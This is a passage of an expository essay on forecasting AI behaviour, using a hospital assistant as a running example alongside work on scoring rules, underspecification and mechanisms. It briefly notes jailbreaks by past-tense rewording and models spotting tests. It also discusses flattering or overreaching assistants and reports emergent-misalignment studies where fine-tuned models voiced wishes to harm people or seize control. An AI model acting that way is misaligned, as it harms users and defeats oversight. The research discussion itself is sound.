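Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can be refuted, against the obvious objection that they are too vague ever to be wrong. He held them to the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, whom he admired, that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, describes a tension between the two men's views. Popper's standard, as commonly read, calls for tests against particular measurements, while Hayek wanted to relax that demand so that theories could contain more complicated relationships.

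The hospital's staff can test the pattern in their equation without knowing a or b beforehand. Suppose that the share of full messages is 40% in October, 50% in November and 60% in December, and that doctors check enough conversations to make sampling error negligible. They find accuracies of 72% in October and 75% in November. A straight line fits any two points, so the first real test comes in December, when accuracy must be 78% if the pattern holds. If it is 70%, then either a or b has changed or the equation lacks a variable.

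The forecast that the assistant's accuracy "will reflect a complex interplay of patients, technology and institutions" would fit an accuracy of 95% or 40%. "Accuracy will rise with the share of full messages unless other factors intervene" also fits any result until the forecaster names the factors, because someone can blame any fall on one of them.

Forecasters can explain away the failure of a precise forecast too. As Scheall points out, someone who believes that all swans are white can dismiss reports of black swans in Australia by claiming that the climate there distorts bird watchers' vision. Forecasters can guard against this by listing in advance which excuses they will accept. The hospital might accept only a model update or a change in how doctors grade the advice.

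The introduction to Hayek's essay adds that researchers can often test a pattern at a single point by predicting the boundary where one kind of behaviour gives way to another. The comparison of assistants A and B has such a boundary. If B still does better when 70% of messages are full, at least one of the four assumed accuracies is wrong.

### Predicting an outcome without the path to it

A forecaster can sometimes predict how a process will end without being able to predict any of the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives two examples. A visitor to an unfamiliar city, driven to the airport by a local friend, can't predict which way he will turn at any junction but confidently expects to arrive. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and would guess the same moves for him as for an ordinary grandmaster. But believing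 that Kasparov is the better player means assigning more probability to final positions in which he has won, so a series of defeats would count against that belief.

As a program gets better at chess, an observer becomes less able to predict its moves but more confident that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, names this state of knowledge after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

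A thought experiment in the same article shows that the confidence doesn't come from predicting the moves, even roughly. In each position, an observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move in any position, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that she missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

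The extra information is about aims and ability. Yudkowsky's passenger has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. This kind of prediction doesn't require the system being predicted to have anything like a human mind. A reader's comment under the essay compares the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes a room's temperature predictable even though nobody knows when the heating will switch on.

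Suppose that a patient asks the hospital's assistant for an appointment this week. The director can't foresee which dates it will check or what it will ask, but she may reasonably expect the patient to get an appointment. She has to assume that the assistant's instructions and training direct it to book one, that it can operate the calendar, that the calendar is accurate and that there is a free slot. Even if all of this is true, she can't tell how the assistant will get the appointment. It might make room by moving another patient's. Chess players can ignore this problem because the rules already exclude illegal moves, but the director needs a separate exclusion forecast that the assistant won't move other patients' appointments, preferably backed by a calendar program that refuses such changes.

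Knowing the system's goal matters most, but with a language model the goal is also the hardest assumption to check. Suppose the hospital's records show that most patients received sound advice and left satisfied. A system could have produced those records whether its training led it to aim for sound advice or for pleasing patients. The two goals would lead to different behavior with a patient who is determined to get antibiotics he doesn't need. If the director has assumed the wrong goal, her forecast will be worse for a more capable assistant, because it will more reliably achieve the goal it actually has.

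Forecasters can make some predictions even when they don't know a system's goal. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what an agent's past actions have brought about and expecting more of the same, although two descriptions may fit equally well, as with the hospital's records. Some methods are also useful for many goals. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. An observer may therefore be surer of a system's methods than of its goals, and could forecast that a capable agent will try to obtain the information its task requires. Such forecasts are coarse and assume that the system is pursuing some goal competently.

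Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

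At most this shows that no unaided person could predict every decision. Someone might still predict many of them, since even a beginner can predict a chess champion's move when only one is legal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim about chess programs to predictions made "without machine aid", because anyone with a copy of the program could run it. In very simple settings such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so greater intelligence adds nothing unpredictable. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. His result is therefore compatible with most of the kinds of forecast the hospital needs, including frequencies and exclusions.

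### Making forecasts checkable

A forecast of any kind is evidence of a forecaster's skill only if others can check it. "The assistant will do well this winter" needs a date, such as the end of January, and a fixed measurement, such as the share of 400 randomly chosen conversations in which two doctors who don't know the forecast judge the advice to be right. It also needs a baseline, because a forecast adds nothing if it is no more accurate than assuming last month's figure will repeat.

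Forecasts that give probabilities need a scoring rule as well. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all cases. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives the next patient a 90% chance of right advice scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the advice is right and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

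p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would not be proper. If the true probability were 75%, a forecaster who stated 75% would expect a penalty of 0.375, while one who claimed to be certain would expect only 0.25.

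In the hospital, half the messages are full, and accuracy is 90% for full messages and 60% for partial ones. Three ways of forecasting each patient's result would perform as follows.

| Forecast for each patient | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for everyone, from the doctors' test | 0.210 |
| 75% for everyone, from last month's results | 0.1875 |
| 90% after a full message, 60% after a partial one | 0.165 |

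Predicting from the test score works worse than the simple baseline, and predicting from reading the message works better than both. With 400 checked conversations, chance would rarely reverse this order.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds a general framework on such scores. It proposes forecasting a "validity indicator", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, instead of the system's full behaviour. A predictor can then forecast whether the assistant will succeed without writing its reply. The framework defines the unpredictability of a system in use as the lowest expected score that any predictor from an allowed family can reach. The hospital's figure is 0.1875 for predictors that ignore the message and 0.165 for those that may use its type. Even the best predictor may leave some uncertainty. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives an expected score of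 0.21 even to someone who knows that probability.

An invented example in the same paper involves six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple rule predicts each of them well. Predicting the failures of two others takes a rule that combines both conditions, and the last two fail in no obvious pattern. Passengers would do better with one of the first two cars, because they would know when to stay at home. But predictability alone is not enough, since a car that always crashed would be perfectly predictable.

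The framework also defines a "validity envelope", the largest part of a system's use in which it performs well enough and a predictor's error stays small enough. If the hospital requires 90% accuracy and a Brier score of at most 0.1, the envelope contains only the full messages, for which the Brier score is 0.09. The assistant could answer those and pass the rest to nurses. It would then make about 500 wrong recommendations a month instead of 2,500, and the nurses would have 5,000 more patients to advise. But a message that omits a crucial symptom may look full. The hospital could use a second predictor that reads the assistant's reply before the patient sees it. Reading the reply generally makes errors easier to spot but takes extra time. Both predictors learn from past cases, and their measured errors apply only while new cases resemble those.

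### Testing the developer's predictions

Alan Chan of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes similar checks for companies that build models in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In his example, a regulator must approve high-risk models before release. The developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator designs further tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests in detail but keeps the developer from running them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. A developer that predicts badly has shown it doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator could demand more testing, impose closer monitoring or block the release.

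Chan proposes this but reports no trial of it. He uses accuracy of about 50% as the chance baseline for yes-or-no questions, which can be far too low. If a model succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100, a developer who always predicts success scores 90% without understanding the model. Chan also makes a better suggestion, that the regulator could compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. Asking for probabilities and applying a Brier score would also distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

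Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may harm society more than overestimating it, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate. For example, if a regulator used the Brier score but doubled the penalty whenever the model turned out to succeed at a dangerous task, a developer who believed the chance of success was 50% would get the best expected score by stating 67%. The regulator could correct for this if it knew that all developers were responding to the rule in the same way. Chan suggests judging developers' reasoning as well as their forecasts, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

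Chan also raises a doubt about the whole idea. A developer that is unsure how its results generalise could run more tests, and if those went well, it might be justified in trusting the model even though some results had surprised the developer. Chan also acknowledges that forecasting behaviour in deployment requires knowing both which situations will arise and how the model will respond to them, and his proposal covers only the responses. A developer could correctly predict 90% accuracy for full messages and 60% for partial ones, but the hospital director would still have to find out how many of her patients write each kind.

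## When a few variables are enough

So far, forecasts of the hospital assistant's accuracy have used one fact about patients, whether they write full or partial messages. Patients also differ in age, mood and spelling, and the assistant's web search returns different pages from one day to the next. A forecaster can ignore most of these differences if they affect the assistant's accuracy only through a few variables.

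In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, John Wentworth argues that a few variables can be enough, using a story about early scientists who want to know how fast a sled will slide down a slope. They have no theory, so for all they know, billions of things could matter, including the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill. They standardise the sled, its load, the surface and the angle, and keep adding controls. Once they hold about a dozen variables fixed, the sled reaches nearly the same speed on every run. The phase of the moon changed during those runs while the speed stayed nearly constant, so the scientists can leave the moon out.

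Other things may still affect the sled indirectly. A cold night can speed it up by icing the slope, but scientists who have measured the surface don't need to know about the weather. Wentworth thinks most of the world works this way, because things interact directly only with what is near them.

The experiment gives the scientists a list of variables to measure, but it doesn't show how fast other sleds will go on other hills. Wentworth hopes the same list will be enough for those sleds and hills, though it might not be. A sled on a steeper hill goes faster and meets more air resistance, so the wind could matter there even if it made no visible difference on the gentle slope.

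### Screening off

Variable X screens off W from outcome Y when, once X is known, W gives no further information about Y. In symbols,

I(Y;W|X) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning W reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about Y when the forecaster already knows X. If H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X, then

I(Y;W|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,W).

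Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an outcome with distinct values, such as right or wrong advice, uncertainty can't fall below zero, so I(Y;W|X) can't exceed H(Y|X). This limit applies to every possible W, including variables that nobody has thought of. If X predicts Y almost perfectly, other variables can add only a little information about Y, and if the prediction is perfect, they can add none. In Wentworth's version, scientists who can predict the sled's speed to within 1% on 99% of runs know that, on those runs, everything else can affect only the last 1% of the speed.

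In the hospital, a forecaster who knows only that overall accuracy is 75% has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a given patient will get the right advice. Learning whether the message is full or partial reduces this to 0.72 bits, so other causes could still matter a lot. If the assistant were right for 99% of patients of every kind, only 0.08 bits would remain. But with 10,000 patients a month, 100 would still get the wrong advice, and a single unknown cause could account for all of them. Approximate screening off therefore provides little reassurance about rare disasters.

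The assistant's replies are also a case of exact screening off. The model's weights, the system prompt, the text of the conversation, the results from the tools and the random numbers used to pick words together fix the reply. A patient's income or medical knowledge can change it only by changing what the patient types, unless the hospital gives the assistant access to patients' records. But the text doesn't screen off the patient's illness from whether the reply is right, because two people with different illnesses may send the same words. A forecaster also doesn't have the text in advance and so needs a short summary of it. "Full or partial" is a crude summary that leaves out tone, for example.

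Researchers have found a better summary for one kind of failure. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples are bad in a narrow way, such as containing insecure code, the model may start to misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a single measurement that predicts which prompts will elicit it. For each prompt, the researchers measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of that prompt and its average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The greater the distance, the less likely the prompt was to elicit misbehaviour after fine-tuning. The same distance had almost no correlation with misbehaviour in the original models (−0.067), so it wasn't just identifying prompts that already caused problems. A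 developer can calculate the distance before fine-tuning begins. However, the finding is a trend across prompts and doesn't establish that, once the distance is known, nothing else about a prompt helps predict misbehaviour.

### Predicting the distribution but not the throw

Few useful forecasts come close to determining a single outcome. Wentworth deals with chance by having the forecaster predict a distribution of outcomes instead. Nobody can predict how one throw of a die will land, but in 6,000 throws of a fair die, the number of sixes will be between 943 and 1,057 about 95 times out of 100. The distribution is nearly the same each time, so whatever else varies from throw to throw has almost no effect on it.

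Something similar happens when developers train AI models. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others not. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could have seen a sudden jump.

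Zhao and colleagues then took a language model with half a billion weights, randomised part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the scores formed two clusters, and above 20% all 80 versions did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size reached that level consistently at 10%. The experiment only imitates separate training runs, because fully training a large model many times would have cost too much. A developer who trains one large model faces the same limit and gets only one result, so even a well-founded 80% chance that the model will learn a skill leaves a 20% chance that it won't.

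### Variables held constant by accident

A weak point in this reasoning is that if W never changes during the experiment, I(Y;W|X) is zero however strongly W affects Y. In Wentworth's example, if every run takes place at roughly the same air pressure, the scientists will get repeatable speeds and never learn whether pressure matters. Similarly, if someone had filed down one corner of the die, thousands of throws would give a stable distribution but would not show that the filed corner affected it.

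Repeating the experiment in another place may expose such a variable. Where it doesn't, Wentworth argues that a condition that stays the same in every laboratory will probably stay the same outside too. For example, people almost always ride sleds at ordinary air pressure, so a rule that ignores pressure will work except in unusual places such as space.

For an AI system, this reply holds when the condition is the same in tests and in use for a lasting reason. If every test of the hospital's assistant ran on one type of computer chip, that hardly matters as long as the assistant will run on the same type when patients use it. The reply is weaker if the hospital gives the assistant a new tool, such as access to laboratory results, because no test included the errors that the tool might introduce. It is also weaker for new users. If most of the doctors' test cases were about adults, the assistant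 would have had little testing on parents' questions about babies.

The reply does not hold when there are attackers. A condition that almost never arises in ordinary use does no harm to sled riders, but attackers search for such conditions because developers are unlikely to have tested them. For example, rewording requests in the past tense got round some models' refusals, and few ordinary users would have stumbled on that. Every laboratory's tests may also share signs that the conversation is a test, which models can sometimes detect and which are absent in deployment.

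An epidemic shows how a variable can stay constant for a while and then change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard model in which an infection spreads at a rate β and people stay infectious for D days on average. At first almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can be used to estimate only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5, and also β = 0.15 with D = 20. The two versions diverge only when the number of susceptible people begins to fall. In the first, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30%. More data from the early weeks would not help a forecaster choose between them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

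### Models that ordinary tests cannot tell apart

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data. The data don't determine which of these models the developer gets, so the result may depend on the random seed. The models may behave differently from one another when conditions change.

Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the usual test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the usual test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. If poor training data had been the only problem, all 50 should have got worse in much the same way.

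D'Amour and colleagues also studied changes like those that threaten Wentworth's reply. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of fine-tuning. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data. The predictors all did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied much more on a non-British group, and success in one group was only weakly related to success in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). For a simple type of network, they showed mathematically that an adversary could make a small change to the inputs that tripled one trained network's error while barely affecting another with the same test score.

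The language experiments used BERT, which predates the era of chat assistants. They produced 100 versions that identified whom a pronoun refers to, with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The versions relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to very different degrees. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

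These experiments are old, and the evidence on newer language models is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outlying runs, training generally followed the same course whatever the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked at particular skills in models of the same family and sizes, and found that some appear suddenly and at random during training, when the model learns which earlier words to use for the task. Individual skills can therefore emerge at random even when training as a whole follows a consistent course.

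Larger models may be easier to forecast when the random seed is unknown. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagreed about the probability of each next word. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which is a problem for a hospital because many disease names are rare.

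Fine-tuning can bring the variation back. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 fine-tuned versions of two language models. Versions that differed only in their seed received different harmfulness scores, and such seemingly minor choices often changed the safety measurements substantially. None of this work involved retraining the largest current models many times, so it doesn't show how strongly underspecification affects them. But it gives forecasters reason to doubt that models with the same training and the same score will be equally safe.

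The finished weights screen off the seed from behaviour under new conditions, but the training data and test score together do not. So if the hospital fine-tunes its own assistant, the staff should test the exact version they intend to release on unusual cases, and again after every retraining, even if only the seed has changed.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The sled scientists could keep adding controls until the speed settled down. Social scientists made a similar large effort to predict how families' lives would turn out, and the outcomes stayed unpredictable. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether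 the family had been evicted. The data contained 12,942 variables for each family, from surveys, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept back the rest for scoring.

The score, R², is 0 for a team that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best results were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. A simple model with four variables also predicted poorly, but it did nearly as well as the best entries, which could draw on thousands of variables, and better than many others. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome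 itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went on to interview 40 of the families about the children's grades. They divide a prediction's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

Here f(X) is the prediction for someone with recorded characteristics X. The first term on the right, the "irreducible error", measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The last term, the "learning error", measures how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those people.

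The interviews suggested three sources of the irreducible error. Some causes arose after the data used for prediction had been collected. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school from his basement during the term for which his grades were predicted, and often played video games there. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. Other causes were missing from the survey, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school every morning. Others were measured too coarsely, as with a girl who physically fought with her mother but could only tick "not very close", like children with much milder difficulties. The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

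Adding thousands of variables may not help either, because of learning error. Even if an expert chose just 1,000 variables and let them combine only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. More variables could reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error, while data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results when the time horizon is very short, or when a few variables summarise what matters, for example when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its next one. The hospital's monthly accuracy may be such a case while the model stays the same, but a particular patient's health in six years is not.

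Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" because measuring better variables may remove error that today's variables can't. So nobody can know that an outcome is unpredictable in principle. They are right, but Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of variables, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The objection is also no reason to expect better variables soon, and the hospital director has to decide with the data she can get this year.

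### Individuals and averages

Predictions can be good for a group even when they are poor for its individual members. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely. This also applies to a model's answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, with five random seeds. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the five versions averaged 85% accuracy, and their scores typically varied by half a percentage point or less. Yet any two of them gave different answers to about one question in twenty. Changing the seed would therefore have invalidated a list of the questions the model would get wrong, but not a forecast of its overall accuracy.

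Errors average out when they are largely independent. If n outcomes each have variance σ², and any two have covariance c, then

variance of their average = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

As n grows, the first term shrinks but the second approaches c. Covariance arises when the outcomes share a cause that the forecaster doesn't know.

Suppose an update leaves the hospital's assistant right for either 79% or 71% of patients, with equal chances, and the staff don't know which. Each patient still has a 75% chance of getting the right advice. If patients' results were independent, the number of right recommendations among 10,000 would have a standard deviation of 43. With the update, the standard deviation is about 400, and the number will be near 7,900 or 7,100 but hardly ever near the average of 7,500. The correlation between any two patients' results is below 0.01, too small for staff to notice by comparing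 pairs of patients. Including ten times as many patients would not make the forecast of the percentage noticeably more precise.

Combining several predictions fails for the same reason when the predictions share errors. Salganik and colleagues tried combining the teams' predictions and gained little. The teams used varied methods, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Nearly all the teams did badly on the same children, often those with unusually high or low grades.

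Asking one model the same question repeatedly has this limitation too. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with vague descriptions, so the instructions were underspecified rather than the training. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague tasks from one standard set, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically, so a user could not have detected the vagueness by comparing them. The model's consistent reading may sometimes have been what the user wanted, but the agreement did not show whether it was. If the hospital's assistant answers each message ten times and gives the majority's advice, it will remove occasional errors but keep every consistent misreading. Pooling results from forty hospitals that use the same model has the same weakness, since one faulty update would reach them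 all. Pooling results across different models helps only to the extent that the models fail with different patients.

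## Inferring tendencies from mechanisms

Knowing the mechanisms behind a regularity may help when a change can't be predicted from pooled results, as Fleetwood suggested. Forecasters who know what produces a result may be able to work out which way it will move under conditions nobody has observed.

### Mechanisms and tendencies

The philosopher Mario Bunge defined a mechanism as a process in a concrete system that can bring about or prevent some change in it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In one of its examples, a nerve cell releases molecules that cross a small gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its electrical charge. The cells and molecules are the entities, and releasing, crossing and binding are the activities. A complete description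 explains how each step produces the next. If someone draws A → B → C but can't say how B produces C, a forecaster can't tell which new conditions would break that link.

Machamer and colleagues wrote about neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether their account fits minds or societies. Philosophers in this tradition have generally not tried to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. A useful working definition of a mechanism in an open system is a set of parts and activities organised so that they tend to bring about, or prevent, a certain change. "Tend to" replaces "regular" because an intact mechanism may produce no regular result when other causes interfere.

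Bhaskar used the word "tendency" for what a mechanism contributes when something triggers it, whether or not the effect is visible. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses "capacities" in much the same sense. Aspirin keeps its capacity to relieve headaches even when someone takes it, spends the evening beside a loudspeaker and feels no better. Machamer and colleagues object that nobody knows aspirin has this capacity until they know that it relieves headaches. A forecaster therefore needs evidence of the activity before attributing a capacity to a system.

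Cartwright also argued that if the world consists of capacities that help and hinder one another, regular results come from "nomological machines". These are stable arrangements of parts with stable capacities, shielded well enough that running them repeatedly gives the same kind of result. The solar system is a natural example, shielded because nothing massive enough to disturb the planets' orbits comes near. People have to build most of the others, including the hospital's test. The whole arrangement produced the test's steady 90%, but the assistant takes only its own capacities into deployment.

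### From a mechanism to a forecast

Suppose the hospital's director worries that the assistant will give in to patients who want antibiotics for a cold. Her proposed mechanism is that the developer trained the model partly on people's ratings of its replies, people tend to rate agreement highly, and training therefore made agreement more likely.

Her staff first try to establish each part of the explanation. The developer can confirm that it used ratings, and the ratings would show whether people favoured agreement. The staff can't check the last link directly, because it runs through billions of weights that nobody can read. They can test it indirectly, to some extent, by sending the assistant pairs of messages that are identical except that one adds "I think I need antibiotics". Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends antibiotics in response to 10% of the plain messages and 25% of the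 others.

These pairs also show that the tendency is present in the exact version that patients will use. Results from the developer's previous model would have been weaker evidence. When evidence from one setting has to be applied to another, the philosopher Daniel Steel's method is to compare the two at the stages where they are likely to differ.

A patient triggers the tendency by stating a wish. If 3,000 patients a month have colds that need no antibiotics, and 600 of them ask for antibiotics, the tendency adds 15% of 600, or 90 wrong recommendations a month.

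Then the staff list what could counteract it. An instruction in the system prompt might cut the 25% to 13%, which would leave only 18 extra errors. A stricter instruction might make the assistant overcorrect for such requests and recommend antibiotics to these patients less often than to others, which would reverse the effect. The effects of two causes don't always add together, so the staff have to test the instruction together with the requests.

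The director can forecast that patients who ask for antibiotics will wrongly be recommended them more often than similar patients who don't ask, provided that the model stays the same and the system prompt contains no instruction about antibiotics. She can't be sure that she has listed every counteracting cause, but she has named the ones that would excuse a failed forecast. If it fails when none of them is present, she should conclude that something is wrong with her account of the mechanism.

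### One cause, two opposed mechanisms

The social theorist Jon Elster collected cases in which people understand the mechanisms involved but can't infer their net effect. A higher income tax makes an extra hour of work pay less, which gives people a reason to work fewer hours. It also makes them poorer, which gives them a reason to work more. Theory alone doesn't determine whether hours will rise or fall. Elster concluded that mechanisms often let people explain an event they couldn't have predicted.

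The assistant will reassure some patients who would otherwise have come to the hospital's emergency department, and alarm others who would have stayed at home. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly users would have come in without it. If it keeps 15% of them at home and sends in 5% of the other 8,000, visits rise by 100. If it sends in only 3%, visits fall by 60. The two effects cancel out at 3.75%, and nobody could estimate the true rate that precisely from the mechanisms alone. A randomised trial would measure the net effect directly, but even with 5,000 patients in each group, its margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than either change (1 and 0.6 points).

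Opposed mechanisms can support some forecasts even when their net effect is unknown. Another of Elster's cases is the children of alcoholics, some of whom drink heavily while others never touch alcohol. Suppose 10% of other people's children become heavy drinkers and 10% abstain, while among alcoholics' children each share is 25%. The two effects may leave average consumption unchanged, and nobody can predict how much a given child will drink. A forecaster who knows both mechanisms can still predict fewer moderate drinkers among alcoholics' children. Similarly, the hospital's director could predict that the assistant will change who comes to the emergency department, even if she can't predict whether the total will rise.

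### Context, mechanism and outcome

Evaluators of social programmes face the same difficulty, since a policy that succeeds in one town may fail in the next. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley addressed it in 1997 with realist evaluation, which explains each outcome by a mechanism working in a particular context. One of their examples is security cameras in car parks. A camera can't physically stop a thief, but it might lead to arrests, frighten thieves away or attract more drivers, whose presence puts thieves off. Each mechanism depends on different circumstances. Arrests, for instance, require someone to watch the screens and police near enough to respond. An evaluator who asks only whether cameras work will average the results of car parks where different mechanisms operated.

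The chatbot trial in the Chinese hospital, where prescriptions fell mainly among physicians open to patients' input, fits this scheme well. Plausibly, patients raised the chatbot's cautions with their doctors (the mechanism), and receptive doctors (the context) prescribed less (the outcome). If so, the chatbot should reduce prescriptions less in a hospital with more authoritarian doctors. This forecast is more informative than the average effect, and it would be wrong if prescriptions fell just as much there.

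The weakness of realist evaluation is that an evaluator can always find another context to explain a disappointing result. Ten yes-or-no features of patients and doctors give 1,024 combinations. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly across them, each group would have about ten patients, and some groups would show large effects by chance. Pawson and Tilley accept any research method that suits the question. Later writers have argued for realist randomised trials, in which researchers can name the contexts that matter before they see the results.

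### Reading tendencies from inside a model

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, may eventually fill the gap that the director's account left at the weights. One method uses "persona vectors", which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as flattery. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some conversations and to avoid it in others, and record the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The persona vector is a difference of averages:

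v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it).

Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along v. They can also steer it by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

If a developer measured flattery this way before and after an update, a shift along v would be a reason to forecast more flattery, possibly before any patient noticed it. The developer could not predict from the shift alone how often the model would flatter patients, because that also depends on what patients write and on how large a shift it takes to change a reply. The method also works only if someone has already thought of flattery and described it. A hospital that reaches the model only through the developer's website couldn't use the method, because it never sees the activations.

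### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind.

Betley and colleagues found this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Edward Turner and colleagues, who later reproduced the effect in smaller models, reported that experts surveyed before publication had found it highly unexpected. So neither the discoverers nor the wider field knew of a mechanism from which they could have predicted the result.

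The effect is also less general than early descriptions suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% misalignment rate first reported came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they tested 12 open models with two random seeds each, only two models showed it with both seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

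#### The persona explanation

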